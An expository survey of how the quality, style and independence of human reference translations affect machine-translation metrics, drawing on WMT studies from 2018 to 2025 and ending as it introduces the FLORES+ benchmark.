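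The two versions differ in more than the reference. Freitag and colleagues tuned the standard version on the whole 2018 set, half of which is reverse-created, and the other on the source-original half alone. Only one version has an ensemble. The experiment therefore compares two ways of developing a system, not just two references. The difference in tuning data probably didn't help the paraphrases, though, because the reverse-created half was the reason back-translation survived in the standard version.

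In the last column of the table, the version tuned on paraphrases leads by 2.8 points on sentences with original German references, although its final tuning used no such sentences. It also leads when scored against a paraphrase of the second translation (13.5 to 13.1), so it had not simply adapted to one linguist's style.

Scores of 13 or 14 can still be meaningful, because BLEU depends heavily on the reference. The better-scoring version falls from 45.0 to 36.7 when scored against the second standard translation, even though its output is the same. The small range does make a gain of 0.3 look like noise to anyone used to ordinary BLEU scores, but this gain was statistically significant over the whole test set. Paraphrases are probably a poor basis for sentence-level BLEU, because many outputs will not share a single 4-gram with them.

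### Learned metrics at WMT 2020

WMT's yearly competition for metrics included a paraphrased English–German reference in 2020, so researchers could test the idea on COMET and BLEURT-extended, two metrics trained on human ratings. Mathur and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between each metric and WMT's human scores, first for 11 machine systems and then with a human translation added. Translation A was WMT's primary reference, and translation B was a second one. Each cell gives the correlation with a standard reference, then with the paraphrase.

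| Metric | Machine systems only | With translation B added | With translation A added |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.825 → 0.830 | 0.458 → 0.868 | 0.672 → 0.665 |
| chrF | 0.862 → 0.883 | 0.599 → 0.919 | 0.772 → 0.645 |
| COMET | 0.863 → 0.858 | 0.854 → 0.894 | 0.879 → 0.822 |
| BLEURT-extended | 0.870 → 0.860 | 0.888 → 0.896 | 0.883 → 0.838 |

When only machine systems were compared, the paraphrased reference made almost no difference to how well BLEU performed, and the two learned metrics did slightly worse with it, so the large gain of 2018 did not recur. The human scores may be part of the reason, since they came from the same raters who had ranked the paraphrased reference last. Raters who prefer literal translations would also score literal systems too highly, and a metric that corrects for this bias would then seem to disagree with human judgment.

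The paraphrase was much more useful for comparing machines with people. According to WMT's announcement of the competition, *metrics task* (2020), BLEU ranked nine machine systems above translation A when translation B was the reference. With the paraphrase as the reference, BLEU ranked both human translations above all the machines, as professional translators later did under MQM. The paraphrase had less room to improve COMET and BLEURT-extended, because they already handled translation B well with a standard reference.

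The losses in the last column again depend on the human scores, so they may not be evidence against paraphrases. WMT's raters had ranked translation A below two machine systems. When Mathur and colleagues had ten professional linguists rate all three again, A came first with 84.1 points, and the machine systems scored 74.7 and 73.7. The average metric score with the paraphrase had already ranked the three in this order.

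Still, most metrics that used the paraphrase scored translation A above translation B, while both WMT's raters and the MQM translators preferred B. The linguists had apparently written the paraphrase from translation A, and it probably kept enough of A's wording to bias the metrics towards A. A paraphrase is therefore a biased reference for comparing the translation it came from with another one.

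Later research also found that learned metrics are less sensitive to the style of the reference. *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* (2023) took machine translations from WMT 2021 in which professional annotators had marked no errors, and used them as stand-ins for post-edited references. As the title suggests, metrics trained on human ratings can learn to handle such references.

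### Why they did not become standard

Freitag and colleagues recommended a single paraphrased reference for future test sets, but WMT's 2026 data format has no label for paraphrases. Cost is one likely reason. Someone has to translate the test set before someone else can paraphrase the translation, and taking the better of two paraphrases would more than double the cost of paraphrasing. The benefit is also largest for BLEU and similar metrics, which developers can replace with a learned metric without extra human labour.

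The evidence is also narrow, because all the experiments with human paraphrases concern English news translated into German, and most come from the same group at Google. Freitag and colleagues left open whether the results hold for other language pairs. Paraphrased references might help less between languages with more similar word order, where literal references might do less harm.

Paraphrasing also cannot correct a mistranslation. The linguists worked from the German sentence and had to preserve its meaning, so if the translator misunderstood the English, the paraphrase repeats the mistake. This mattered less in 2020, when both human translations were clearly better than any machine. *REBEAL* (2026) compared the references with the machine systems in WMT's MQM evaluations. In 2022 and 2023 the human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs. In the three evaluations of 2024,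 one of which included two references, the references ranked second, sixth, eighth and ninth. If a reference is already worse than several of the systems it is used to evaluate, paraphrasing would make it less literal and, going by the 2020 error counts, probably also less accurate.

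## Four grades of reference for English–Czech translation

A paraphrase repeats whatever mistakes the translator made. Two translation scholars in Prague, Věra Kloudová and David Mraček, avoided this by writing new Czech translations from the English of news articles in WMT's 2020 test set, taking as long as they needed. The articles already had three agency translations, so they now have references of four grades. *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (Zouhar and Bojar, 2024) uses these to measure how much a better reference improves a metric, and which references are worth their price.

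### How the scholars worked

Kloudová and Mraček first planned to combine the best parts of the agency translations and correct them lightly. They wanted an "optimal reference translation", the best that a team of human translators can achieve. But the agency texts had faults in spelling, grammar and word choice and many traces of English, and they needed far more editing and invention than planned, according to *Možnosti a meze tvorby tzv. optimálních referenčních překladů* (Kloudová, Mraček and colleagues, 2023).

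The scholars therefore used the agency translations partly as examples of what to avoid. According to Kloudová's *Optimální referenční překlady* (2023), she and Mraček read the article, marked the failures in all three translations, and checked which passages came from a machine before writing their own version. One of them drafted it, and the other compared the draft with the English and wrote comments, which the first accepted or argued against. They stopped when both agreed on the text and neither could improve it.

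One article quotes a 12-year-old girl whose classmates called her dreadlocks "nappy". An agency translator took this for the British word for a diaper and wrote *plenkové*, "diaper-like". The scholars used a Czech word for tousled hair in one version and wrote in another that the dreadlocks looked like a sparrow's nest.

The scholars produced two versions of many sentences. The first, N1, stays closer to the English in meaning and sentence structure, and the second, N2, reads more like a Czech newspaper. Later experiments use only N1, because the scholars did not write a separate N2 for every segment.

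In *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (Zouhar, Kloudová and colleagues, 2023), 11 people rated N1 and the agency translations from 0 to 6 on 20 excerpts of eight segments each. Four of the raters were professional translators, three were translation students and four had no such training. They also had to edit any segment they rated below 6 until it deserved the top grade. N1 scored highest in every category, from spelling to style. For whole excerpts, it averaged 5.87 and the weakest agency translation 4.81, according to the data in Hugging Face's *Optimal Reference Translations*.

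Raters preferred an agency translation to N1 in only 4% to 6% of cases. Zouhar and colleagues examined these cases and concluded that the rater was usually wrong, though one of the researchers had helped to write N1. The professionals were the strictest raters, giving an average score of 5.0, compared with 5.8 from the untrained raters, who overlooked many errors.

### Agreement with people for each reference

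Zouhar and Bojar number the four references from weakest to best. R1 and R2 come from ordinary agencies, R3 from a high-quality one, and R4 is the scholars' N1. They scored the outputs of 13 WMT 2020 systems for the 160 rated segments against each reference. The table gives the segment-level Kendall's tau between these scores and WMT's human ratings, counting only pairs of outputs whose ratings differed by more than 25 points. COMET20 and COMET22 are two versions of COMET.

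| Reference | BLEU | chrF | TER | COMET20 | COMET22 | BLEURT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.082 | 0.090 | 0.082 | 0.172 | 0.189 | 0.159 | 0.129 |
| R2 | 0.103 | 0.125 | 0.092 | 0.176 | 0.195 | 0.156 | 0.141 |
| R3 | 0.109 | 0.128 | 0.114 | 0.185 | 0.191 | 0.199 | 0.154 |
| R4 | 0.103 | 0.123 | 0.105 | 0.181 | 0.192 | 0.178 | 0.147 |

The weakest reference gives the worst average, but the reference that people rated highest by a wide margin comes second. The differences are small. The average metric orders about 56 of every 100 pairs correctly with R1 and about 58 with R3. The choice of metric matters much more, since COMET22 with its worst reference does far better than BLEU with its best. A version of COMET20 that uses no reference reaches 0.171, so adding R1 barely helped.

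Zouhar and Bojar attribute R4's second place to its sentence structure. Czech uses word order to separate what the reader already knows from what is new, and the scholars often rearranged sentences to do this. For the headline "Three Scottish students named among Europe's best", one reference reads *K evropské špičce nově patří i tři skotští studenti*, roughly "Among Europe's elite there are now also three Scottish students", with the new information at the end. The output Zouhar and Bojar examine keeps the English order and gets a BLEU score of 10 against this reference, 43 against a plainer one that begins with the students, and 100 against one with identical wording. COMET20 also gives it the lowest score against the rearranged reference, although all of these references are good translations.

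They expect this disadvantage to shrink. Systems built on large language models write more fluently, so their outputs should resemble the scholars' Czech more than the literal outputs of 2020 did.

### Machine translation in the official reference

In 2020, WMT forbade agencies to use machine translation for the references. Kloudová, Bojar and Popel (2021) found in *Detecting Post-edited References and Their Effect on Human Evaluation* that the official Czech reference was nevertheless largely post-edited output from ONLINE-B, one of the competing systems. The agency admitted this after their investigation. According to Kloudová's slides, the tool was Google Translate.

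They first became suspicious because of BLEU scores. The table compares ONLINE-B with CUNI-DocTransformer, the system people rated best that year. The second and third references are the other two agency translations.

| Measure | ONLINE-B | CUNI-DocTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating (0–100) | 70.5 | 82.8 |
| BLEU, official reference | 41.1 | 35.9 |
| BLEU, second reference | 31.1 | 36.5 |
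| BLEU, third reference | 26.4 | 30.2 |

The official reference reverses the order of the two systems, although people rated it above every machine translation. In 104 of the 130 articles it was closer to ONLINE-B than to the better system. It still contains some of the machine's mistakes, such as the company name "Endeavor" misspelled as "Endeavour".

Zouhar and Bojar identify this post-edited text in a footnote as R1, the weakest reference, but it is almost certainly R3, the one with the best results. In the 2023 ratings, the official translation ranked second to the scholars' version, which is R3's place if the references are numbered from weakest to best. The 13 systems' average BLEU scores, 37.1 against R3 and 24.2 against R1, also match those in the table for the official and the third reference, respectively. The footnote probably uses the numbering of the published dataset, where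 R1 is the official text.

R3's lead is in doubt because the experiment may have scored R3 against itself. Twelve machine systems took part in the English–Czech competition, and the thirteenth "system" in the dataset is R3, the official reference. If the experiment kept it in, that entry got a perfect score, and WMT's raters also tended to score it highly, so the metrics would look more accurate with R3 than they are. The BLEU averages fit this explanation. The average fell by 6.1 points when raters edited R3 but by only 0.3 when they edited R1. One perfect match among 13 entries would add about five points to the average, and most of that would disappear after editing.

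Even a small effect could matter, because the official reference takes part in 12 of the 78 pairs for each segment. Getting roughly one in 40 more of those pairs right would account for R3's whole lead of 0.007 over R4. Among the other three references, the average tau rises with human-rated quality, from 0.129 to 0.141 to 0.147. So the experiment supports the claim that bad references hurt metrics, but it is weak evidence that excellent ones are worse than good ones.

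### Post-edited references

The 11 raters' edits gave Zouhar and Bojar a corrected version of every reference. The table shows how much the average tau changed when they used these versions instead of the originals.

| Who edited | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained raters | +0.019 | +0.011 | +0.011 | +0.011 |
| Students | +0.009 | +0.005 | +0.001 | −0.002 |
| Professionals | +0.025 | +0.011 | +0.004 | +0.002 |

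Professional editing raises R1 from 0.129 to 0.154, level with the best original reference. The better the translation, the less professional editing improves it. Oddly, untrained raters noticed the fewest errors but improved R3 and R4 more than the professionals did. Perhaps the raters made only the obvious corrections and left the structure alone.

Correcting a reference is cheaper than translating from scratch, but these gains may be hard to repeat. The raters saw all four translations side by side, and at least one professional used a solution from the scholars' version to fix an agency's. An editor with only the weak translation would have less help.

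This kind of post-editing also differs from the agency's in 2020 because here people corrected human translations, which favours no particular system. Post-edited machine output would be as fair only if someone edited the output of every system in the comparison.

### Several references per segment

Zouhar and Bojar scored each output separately against each reference and averaged the results. With all four references the average tau is 0.166, compared with 0.154 for R3 alone. Taking the highest score instead of the average gives 0.165. Most of the gain comes from metrics that compare words or characters. BLEU improves from 0.109 to 0.134, while COMET20 improves only from 0.185 to 0.189, presumably because a learned metric already allows for different wordings.

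The benefit does not depend on the doubtful R3. R2 and R4 together reach 0.157, more than either alone.

To find out how many references are worth having, Zouhar and Bojar drew random sets from all the original and edited versions. The gains were largest up to seven references and negligible after that. They cite earlier work on BLEU in which 100 to 200 sentences with six or seven references each were about as useful as 3,000 sentences with one.

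Seven references cover only a tiny fraction of the possible translations. Bojar, Macháček and colleagues (2013) collected more than 15 million Czech translations of 50 English sentences, about 300,000 for each. The gains probably level off so early partly because the reference set contained only four independent translations, and the other versions repeat much of their wording.

### Spending a fixed budget

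A test set can also use good translations for some segments and cheap ones for the rest. As the mix changed, tau moved almost in a straight line from one reference's value to the other's, although Zouhar and Bojar had feared that mixing might distort the results because outputs score much higher against some references than others. An organiser who can afford good translations for only a quarter of the segments should therefore buy them.

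They also wrote a program that plans such purchases. They assumed a price of 1 per segment for R1 and R2, 2 for R3 and 3 for R4, and gave the four references usefulness values of 1, 2, 4 and 3. The program first assigns the cheapest reference to every segment. Then it repeatedly either swaps a segment's reference for a more useful one or adds another reference to a segment, until the money runs out. It chooses at random but is more likely to pick references whose usefulness most exceeds their price. The difference is 2 for R3, 1 for R2, and 0 for R1 and R4. A setting, λ, determines how often the program swaps rather than adds.

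Suppose a test set has 100 segments and the budget is 200. Assigning R1 to every segment uses 100. Swapping an R1 for an R3 costs 1 more, and adding an R3 next to it costs 2. The remaining 100 could pay for 100 swaps, giving every segment a single R3, for 50 additions, giving half the segments two references, or for a mixture, such as 60 swaps and 20 additions.

The table applies the assumed prices to the published averages for some simple plans.

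| Price per segment | References for every segment | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R2 | 0.141 |
| 2 | R1 and R2 | 0.145 |
| 2 | R3 | 0.154 |
| 3 | R4 | 0.147 |
| 3 | R2 and R3 | 0.166 |
| 7 | all four | 0.166 |

At a price of 2, one better reference is more useful than two cheap ones. At a price of 3, two agency translations do clearly better than the scholars' single translation, and buying all four adds nothing. The program's results are similar. With two or three times the minimum budget, upgrading some segments works better than buying a second reference for all of them. With more money, several references per segment become more useful.

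The prices are assumptions, and the usefulness values come from the same 160 segments on which Zouhar and Bojar tested the program. Someone planning a new test set would not know in advance which agency has a usefulness of 4. If R3's results are inflated, the program also buys too much of R3. The ordinary agencies are the safer guide, and for them a second reference still helps and the poorest translation is still not worth the money it saves.

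### Why the English–German result looks different

Freitag and colleagues found that rewriting English–German references to sound less like translations improved BLEU's ranking of systems. The Czech experiment measured something different, so its apparent finding that natural references don't help may not contradict theirs.

The German figures compare whole systems over 1,997 sentences, while the Czech ones compare outputs for single segments. When outputs are scored against a natural reference, chance matches can strongly affect the score for one segment, but they average out over a test set. The bonus that a literal reference gives to literal systems does not average out. The same natural reference could therefore be poor for judging segments but good for ranking systems. This is the most likely reason the German and Czech results differ, but Zouhar and Bojar acknowledge that 160 segments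 are too few to check it.

Freer rewriting does not explain N1's poor performance as a reference. The German linguists had to change as much as they could, and BLEU scores fell from about 40 to about 12. The scholars' N1 was the more faithful of their two versions, and its average BLEU of 27.3 lies between R1's 24.2 and R2's 31.5. If distance from literal outputs spoiled a reference, the German paraphrases should have done worse than N1. N1 may not be free enough, because it still follows the English structure in many places and so still gives literal systems some advantage.

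The language pair may matter too, since Czech word order is more flexible than German word order, but one experiment on each language is not enough to separate this effect from the other differences between the experiments.

The strength of the systems is a more likely explanation. The paraphrases helped most among the seven best German systems, which made few gross errors, whereas the Czech set includes outputs with broken grammar, which are easy to detect with almost any competent reference. Differences in naturalness matter only once the outputs are mostly correct, and Zouhar and Bojar have the same situation in mind when they predict that the scholars' references will become more useful. Testing this prediction would require scoring translations by current language models against R2 and R4, with the official reference excluded from both the references and the systems.

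## Chinese–English at WMT 2023, where the reference was worse than most systems

In the Chinese–English data for WMT's 2023 metrics competition, most systems translated better than the professional who wrote the reference. Zouhar and Bojar's prediction concerns the opposite case, in which the reference is better than the systems.

For *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2023), eight professional translators marked errors under MQM in 1,177 of the test set's 1,976 sentences. They worked with the full documents and annotated the reference in the same way as the output of 15 systems. The table gives the average error points per sentence for the reference and some of the systems.

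| Translation | Rank of 16 | All texts | News | Manuals | User reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan-BridgeMT | 1 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 1.28 | 2.13 |
| GPT-4, with five examples in the prompt | 2 | 2.31 | 2.26 | 2.01 | 2.39 |
| ONLINE-B | 4 | 3.39 | 3.27 | 1.78 | 3.74 |
| IOL_Research | 11 | 4.59 | 3.60 | 1.85 | 5.63 |
| Human reference | 12 | 4.83 | 5.04 | 5.17 | 4.65 |
| ONLINE-M | 13 | 5.43 | 4.71 | 2.98 | 6.28 |
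| NLLB, a model for about 200 languages | 16 | 6.57 | 6.70 | 2.95 | 7.16 |

The reference had almost the equivalent of one major error per sentence, and 11 of the 15 systems did better. On manuals it came last of 16 entries, although that sample contains only 123 sentences from 14 documents.

*REBEAL* finds at least one marked error in 86.7% of the reference's sentences. That share alone does not explain the reference's low rank, since the English–Chinese reference of 2022 had errors in 86.2% of its segments and still ranked first of 13. However, each segment had three annotators that year, and together they mark more errors than one annotator would.

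### Checking whether the reference was at fault

Freitag and colleagues usually suspect the human evaluation when a human translation does not come first. They had good reason to for this language pair. In 2020, crowd workers had ranked a Chinese–English human translation last, and professionals later ranked it second. They therefore rechecked the annotations of the 2023 reference and confirmed that it contained many errors.

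The year's other results also suggest that the raters were not to blame for the reference's poor result. For English–German, with the same guidelines, the reference came first with 2.96 points against 3.72 for GPT-4. These figures are per paragraph, so they can't be compared with the Chinese–English ones. For Hebrew–English, a human translation also came first, with 1.17 points against 1.33 for GPT-4. This evidence is indirect, because each language pair had its own raters, but a method that underrated human translations in general would probably have ranked these two lower as well.

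### Effect on the metrics

The next table shows the system-level Pearson correlation between several metrics and the MQM scores. GEMBA-MQM prompts GPT-4 to mark errors as an MQM annotator would, without giving it a reference. CometKiwi is the reference-free version of COMET, trained on the same human ratings. XCOMET is a larger model related to COMET that can run with or without a reference.

| Metric | Uses the reference | English–German | Hebrew–English | Chinese–English |
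|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | yes | 0.917 | 0.769 | 0.734 |
| chrF | yes | 0.866 | 0.776 | 0.809 |
| COMET | yes | 0.990 | 0.940 | 0.898 |
| CometKiwi | no | 0.946 | 0.860 | 0.963 |
| XCOMET | yes | 0.980 | 0.950 | 0.927 |
| XCOMET without reference | no | 0.974 | 0.909 | 0.892 |
| MetricX-23 | yes | 0.977 | 0.910 | 0.873 |
| MetricX-23-QE | no | 0.969 | 0.858 | 0.859 |
| GEMBA-MQM | no | 0.993 | 0.939 | 0.991 |

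For Chinese–English, BLEU reached 0.734 and GEMBA-MQM 0.991. The bad reference explains only part of this gap, because BLEU was almost as weak for Hebrew–English, where the reference was usable. A fairer comparison is between COMET, which uses the reference, and CometKiwi, which does not. COMET was ahead for English–German and Hebrew–English, where the reference helped it, but behind for Chinese–English.

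The two strongest trained metrics, XCOMET and MetricX-23, behaved differently, with a slightly higher system-level correlation when they used the faulty reference than when they used none. They apparently learned to use a reference without relying on it too much. For single sentences, XCOMET's correlation was almost the same with the reference (0.650) as without it (0.647), and MetricX-23's was lower with it (0.625) than without it (0.647).

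### A synthetic reference

To measure how much damage the reference had done, Freitag and colleagues built a better one from the translations they had already annotated. For each sentence, a program chose the translation with the fewest error points, from either a system or the human reference, and broke ties at random. If the human version of a sentence had 5 points, GPT-4's had 1 and Lan-BridgeMT's had none, it would choose Lan-BridgeMT's.

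For Chinese–English, the synthetic reference averaged 0.66 error points per sentence, less than one minor error. GPT-4 supplied 314 of its 1,177 sentences, the human reference 209 and Lan-BridgeMT 157, so the human reference was not uniformly bad. Freitag and colleagues wondered whether several translators of uneven ability had shared the work, but the sponsor told them that one person had translated everything.

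The other counts are puzzling because ANVITA, which ranked 14th, supplied 142 sentences, while Yishu, which ranked third, supplied only 18. Random tie-breaking should not favour a weaker system so strongly, so the counts are a poor guide to how many good translations each system produced.

The synthetic reference raised the correlation of every reference-based metric for Chinese–English, at both the sentence and system levels. For English–German, the synthetic reference averaged 0.87 points, and 243 of its 460 paragraphs came from the human reference. It barely changed the segment-level correlations and had mixed effects at the system level, as one would expect when the human reference is already better than every system.

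Freitag and colleagues warn that this method is essentially cherry-picking. Only one translator rated each version of a sentence, so the figure of 0.66 points is too favorable, as were the ratings of the combined German references of 2020.

The ratings used to choose the reference were also used to test the metrics. When a system's sentence becomes the reference, that system matches the reference perfectly and also has the best human score for that sentence, so metrics would agree better with people even if the new reference were no more accurate. This effect seems to be small, because systems supplied almost half of the English–German synthetic reference and the segment-level correlations there hardly changed. Most of the Chinese–English gain therefore probably came from removing errors.

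The method is hard to use in practice because it needs MQM annotations of every system's output, and anyone who has those already has a human ranking and doesn't need a metric. The synthetic reference could still be useful for scoring later systems on the same test set, but it would favour those whose output resembles that of GPT-4 and the other contributors. Freitag and colleagues say a practical method would have to avoid this bias. The substitute references that Kanojia and colleagues built for the 2026 test avoid human annotation by using QE metrics to choose translations, which is how some in the wrong language got in.

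### References edited from a competing system's output

An accurate reference can also be unfair. Hebrew–English had two human references in 2023, and the organisers suspected that one of them, refA, was post-edited output from ONLINE-B, one of the competing systems. They used the other reference for the metrics and scored refA as if it were a system. It came first, with 1.17 points.

ONLINE-B came fourth, with 1.55 points against 1.33 for GPT-4 and 1.38 for ONLINE-A. If the organisers had used refA as the reference, ONLINE-B would have matched it wherever the editor had left the wording alone, including any mistakes the editor had missed. The gaps were only about 0.2 points, so this could easily have moved ONLINE-B to the top. The 2020 English–Czech reference had already given ONLINE-B a higher BLEU score than the system people rated best.

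### Metrics trained on human ratings

*Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* tests how well different metrics handle references of this kind, using error-free machine translations from WMT 2021 as stand-ins. When the researchers compared two systems, they took the reference for each sentence from a third system, so neither was scored against its own output.

In one example, the English sentence says that face masks are mandatory across California, "even in fresh air". The human translator wrote *auch im Freien* ("even outdoors"), and one system wrote the more literal *auch an der frischen Luft*. Both are correct, but other systems that translate literally get more matches when the second is the reference.

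Metrics trained on human ratings usually differ from untrained ones in many other ways, such as the size of the model. To isolate the effect of training, the researchers took one untrained metric, Prism, and trained a copy of it. Prism uses a multilingual translation model in an unusual way, to "translate" the reference into its own language. It measures how probable the system's output is as a result:

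S(y | x) = (1/|y|) × Σ log p(yₜ | x and the earlier words of y)

Prism = ½ × S(output | reference) + ½ × S(reference | output)

Here x is the text the model translates from, y is the text it scores, and |y| is the length of y. Prism's model had learned only from sentences and their translations, not from human judgements. The researchers trained the copy, Prism+FT, on about 280,000 pairs of translations from WMT 2020. In each pair, the same annotator had given one translation a better MQM score than the other. The main training loss was

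loss = max(0, 0.1 − S(better | reference) + S(worse | reference))

which is zero once the better translation scores at least 0.1 higher than the worse one. A second term did the same in the other direction, from output to reference, and a third kept the model from forgetting how to translate.

The table shows results averaged over English–German, English–Russian and Chinese–English, first with the human reference and then with the machine-translated one. Pair accuracy is the share of system pairs that the metric ranks in the same order as people do, so guessing would give 50%.

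| Metric | Segment-level tau, news | Segment-level tau, TED talks | Pair accuracy, news | Pair accuracy, TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.119 → 0.112 | 0.135 → 0.097 | 73.8 → 64.7 | 71.4 → 53.2 |
| chrF | 0.157 → 0.126 | 0.149 → 0.099 | 74.1 → 61.4 | 70.9 → 55.6 |
| Prism | 0.218 → 0.208 | 0.212 → 0.170 | 77.0 → 64.0 | 73.2 → 53.3 |
| Prism+FT | 0.251 → 0.245 | 0.229 → 0.217 | 77.1 → 67.9 | 70.3 → 61.1 |
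| COMET | 0.283 → 0.274 | 0.246 → 0.228 | 69.3 → 68.5 | 76.8 → 68.0 |

The results on single segments support the paper's title. Training reduced Prism's loss on TED talks from 0.042 to 0.012. The trained and untrained versions were closer on news, because the untrained version had lost little there.

The results for ranking whole systems are less reassuring. With machine-translated references, BLEU and the original Prism did little better than guessing on TED talks, and Prism+FT lost about nine percentage points on both kinds of text. Its accuracy fell furthest for English–Russian, from 80.2% to 61.5% on news. The training data contained no English–Russian pairs, so the protection from fine-tuning may depend partly on having ratings for the language being tested. COMET's small loss on news is less impressive because its accuracy with human references was already the lowest in the table.

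A real post-edited reference would probably do more harm than these results suggest. The researchers always took the reference from a third system, so they measured the effect of machine-like wording but not the advantage that a post-edited reference gives the system the editor started from. Almost all the systems also used the same kind of neural network and similar training data. The paper recommends avoiding post-edited references and using trained metrics when post-editing can't be ruled out.

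### Weak references at WMT 2024

For its 2024 competition, WMT tried to catch bad references before using them. According to *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024), different sponsors paid for different language pairs, and professional agencies translated from a common brief. The organisers then scored the references with GEMBA-MQM, where 0 means no errors and −1 means one minor error.

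The Russian and Hindi references scored worst on GEMBA-MQM. The Russian agency revised its work after seeing the scores, and the human evaluation placed its reference in the winning cluster, the top group of entries that statistical tests could not separate. The Hindi agency said its translations were flawless, but its reference, which scored −3.33, landed in the third cluster. GEMBA-MQM missed at least one problem, since the Ukrainian reference also landed in the third cluster despite a respectable score of −1.78.

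Human references were in the winning cluster for 7 of the 11 language pairs, but none came first in the same year's MQM evaluations. These results are compatible because a reference can rank sixth and still belong to the winning cluster if the tests can't distinguish it from the five above it, as is probably the case for English–German. The evaluation method also matters. For English–Spanish, the reference was in the winning cluster under ESA but eighth of 15 under MQM.

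Kocmi and colleagues took the references' good results as a sign that ESA works well. The same assumption, that references should do well, made the 2023 organisers suspect their annotations. It is only safe as long as professional translators are better than the systems.

### Human references at WMT 2025

A year later the assumption no longer held for most language pairs. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that human references were in the winning cluster for only 6 of the 15 pairs that had a reference. The table gives each reference's score, the best system's score, and the range of ranks within which the reference could not be told apart from its neighbours. Scores are ESA ratings from 0 to 100, except in the two MQM rows, which give error points.

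| Language pair | Reference's rank | Reference's score | Best system's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Icelandic | 1 | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English–Estonian | 1 | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English–Japanese | 1 | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| Japanese–Chinese (MQM) | 1 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| English–Korean (MQM) | 1–3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| English–Bhojpuri | 2–3 | 92.6 | 94.9 |
| English–Maasai | 2 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
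| English–Czech | 3–4 | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4–6 | 90.1 | 92.9 |
| English–Ukrainian | 5–8 | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| English–Serbian | 6 | 88.7 | 94.2 |
| English–Russian | 9–11 | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| Czech–German | 9–12 | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English–Chinese | 11–13 | 82.1 | 88.4 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system for 12 of these pairs. Ten systems ranked above the English–Chinese reference, which did about as badly as the Chinese–English reference of 2023.

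WMT again used professional agencies and different sponsors, which the organisers say may explain the uneven quality. They note that these translations do not go through the same checks as sworn translations or published books. For Czech speech, the translators had an advantage over the systems because they worked from automatic transcripts that someone had corrected while watching the videos. The Czech–German reference still ranked no higher than ninth.

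The organisers also had two language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, rate the references without seeing the human results. The Russian reference had the lowest average rating, and people also ranked it low. The Icelandic reference had the second-lowest rating, but it was one of the year's best, and people scored it about ten points above the best system. The Ukrainian reference had the highest rating but was not in the winning cluster.

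The human ranks are not fully reliable either. Annotators who scored the same English–Chinese translations agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.23. For English–Serbian, a researcher with translation experience re-annotated 40 documents because the official annotators had missed some non-existent words and marked correct passages as errors. In the new annotations, the reference was about level with GPT-4.1 and Shy-hunyuan-MT, which had both beaten it in the official ranking, but still clearly behind Gemini. The researcher also marked especially idiomatic passages, which made up about 4% of the reference's words, about 3.5% of Gemini's and 1% or less of GPT-4.1's. A score based only on errors doesn't count such passages, so it may rank careful human translators too low.

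### Does the reference have to be better than the systems?

Freitag and colleagues ended their 2023 analysis with the open question of whether a reference must always be better than a system's translation for a metric to score that translation reliably. If so, a reference with any errors would be useless for evaluating a system that surpasses it.

The WMT 2023 data suggest that a reference doesn't have to be better than the systems to be useful for ranking them. COMET still had a correlation of 0.898 with human scores when it used a reference that was worse than 11 of the 15 systems. Some of that correlation comes from a few weak systems that almost any metric can identify, so the figure is weaker evidence that COMET can rank the best ones. Similarly, Lavie and colleagues found that reference-based metrics beat large language models on single segments in 2025, although most of that year's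 references were outside the winning cluster.

A reference can still rank systems correctly when it is worse than some of them. Suppose system A correctly translates 100 sentences that system B gets wrong, and the two do equally well on the other 1,900. If the reference is right on 70 of those 100, A gets 70 matches and B gets at most 30, because B matches only where the reference contains the same mistake. The metric ranks A first even though A is better than the reference.

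Now suppose the reference is post-edited output from B, and the editor corrected 80 of B's 100 mistakes. This reference is more accurate, and A leads by 80 matches to 20 on the same sentences. But the reference also keeps B's wording in the 1,900 other sentences, and the extra matches there can easily outweigh a lead of 60. A reference's independence can therefore matter more than its accuracy. The 2021 experiment is consistent with this, since its machine-translated references had no marked errors but still gave worse rankings than the human ones.

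Errors that affect all systems alike also do little harm to a ranking. *REBEAL* added seven kinds of error to good references and ranked nine systems with the clean and the damaged versions. For five of the seven, including typing errors, flipped negations and added sentences, at most 2 of the 36 system pairs changed order. The exceptions were references in the wrong language or with swapped names. The result for swapped names is doubtful, because replacing a name raised chrF by 43 points on average, while a wrong name should only remove matches. The altered references were probably closer to the systems' output for some other reason.

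The argument is weaker for the best systems because they mostly differ on difficult sentences, where human translators are also more likely to make mistakes. If the reference were right on only 40 of the 100 sentences in the example and shared B's mistake on more than 40 of the others, the metric would rank B first. Such shared mistakes are plausible when people and machines are both likely to translate a phrase too literally.

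*REBEAL* gives some evidence that flawed references tend to occur with difficult sentences. From the 2024 English–German data, which has two references, the researchers took the 288 segments where the second reference had no marked errors and scored that reference as if it were a system's output. XCOMET's average score was 0.961 where the first reference was also clean and 0.910 where it had errors, and chrF fell from 59.9 to 52.2. CometKiwi, which never uses the first reference, fell at least as much as XCOMET, from 0.963 to 0.895, so the segments with flawed first references were probably harder to translate or to score.

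In 2025 the WMT organisers used a model to pick the most difficult news, speech and social media texts for the test sets, because systems were doing too well on ordinary ones. Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge that this made good references particularly hard to obtain.

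## FLORES+ and reference errors in a benchmark of many languages

WMT's organisers learned that some of their references were poor because annotators rated them alongside the systems. For most languages nobody does this, and researchers often rely on a single shared test set, FLORES+, which has about 2,000 English sentences translated into more than 200 languages. According to *Findings of the WMT 2024 Shared Task* (Burchell, Maillard and colleagues, 2024), the sentences come from the English editions of Wikinews, Wikijunior (books for children) and Wikivoyage (travel guides). The 997 "dev" sentences are for development, and the 1,012 "devtest" sentences are for testing.

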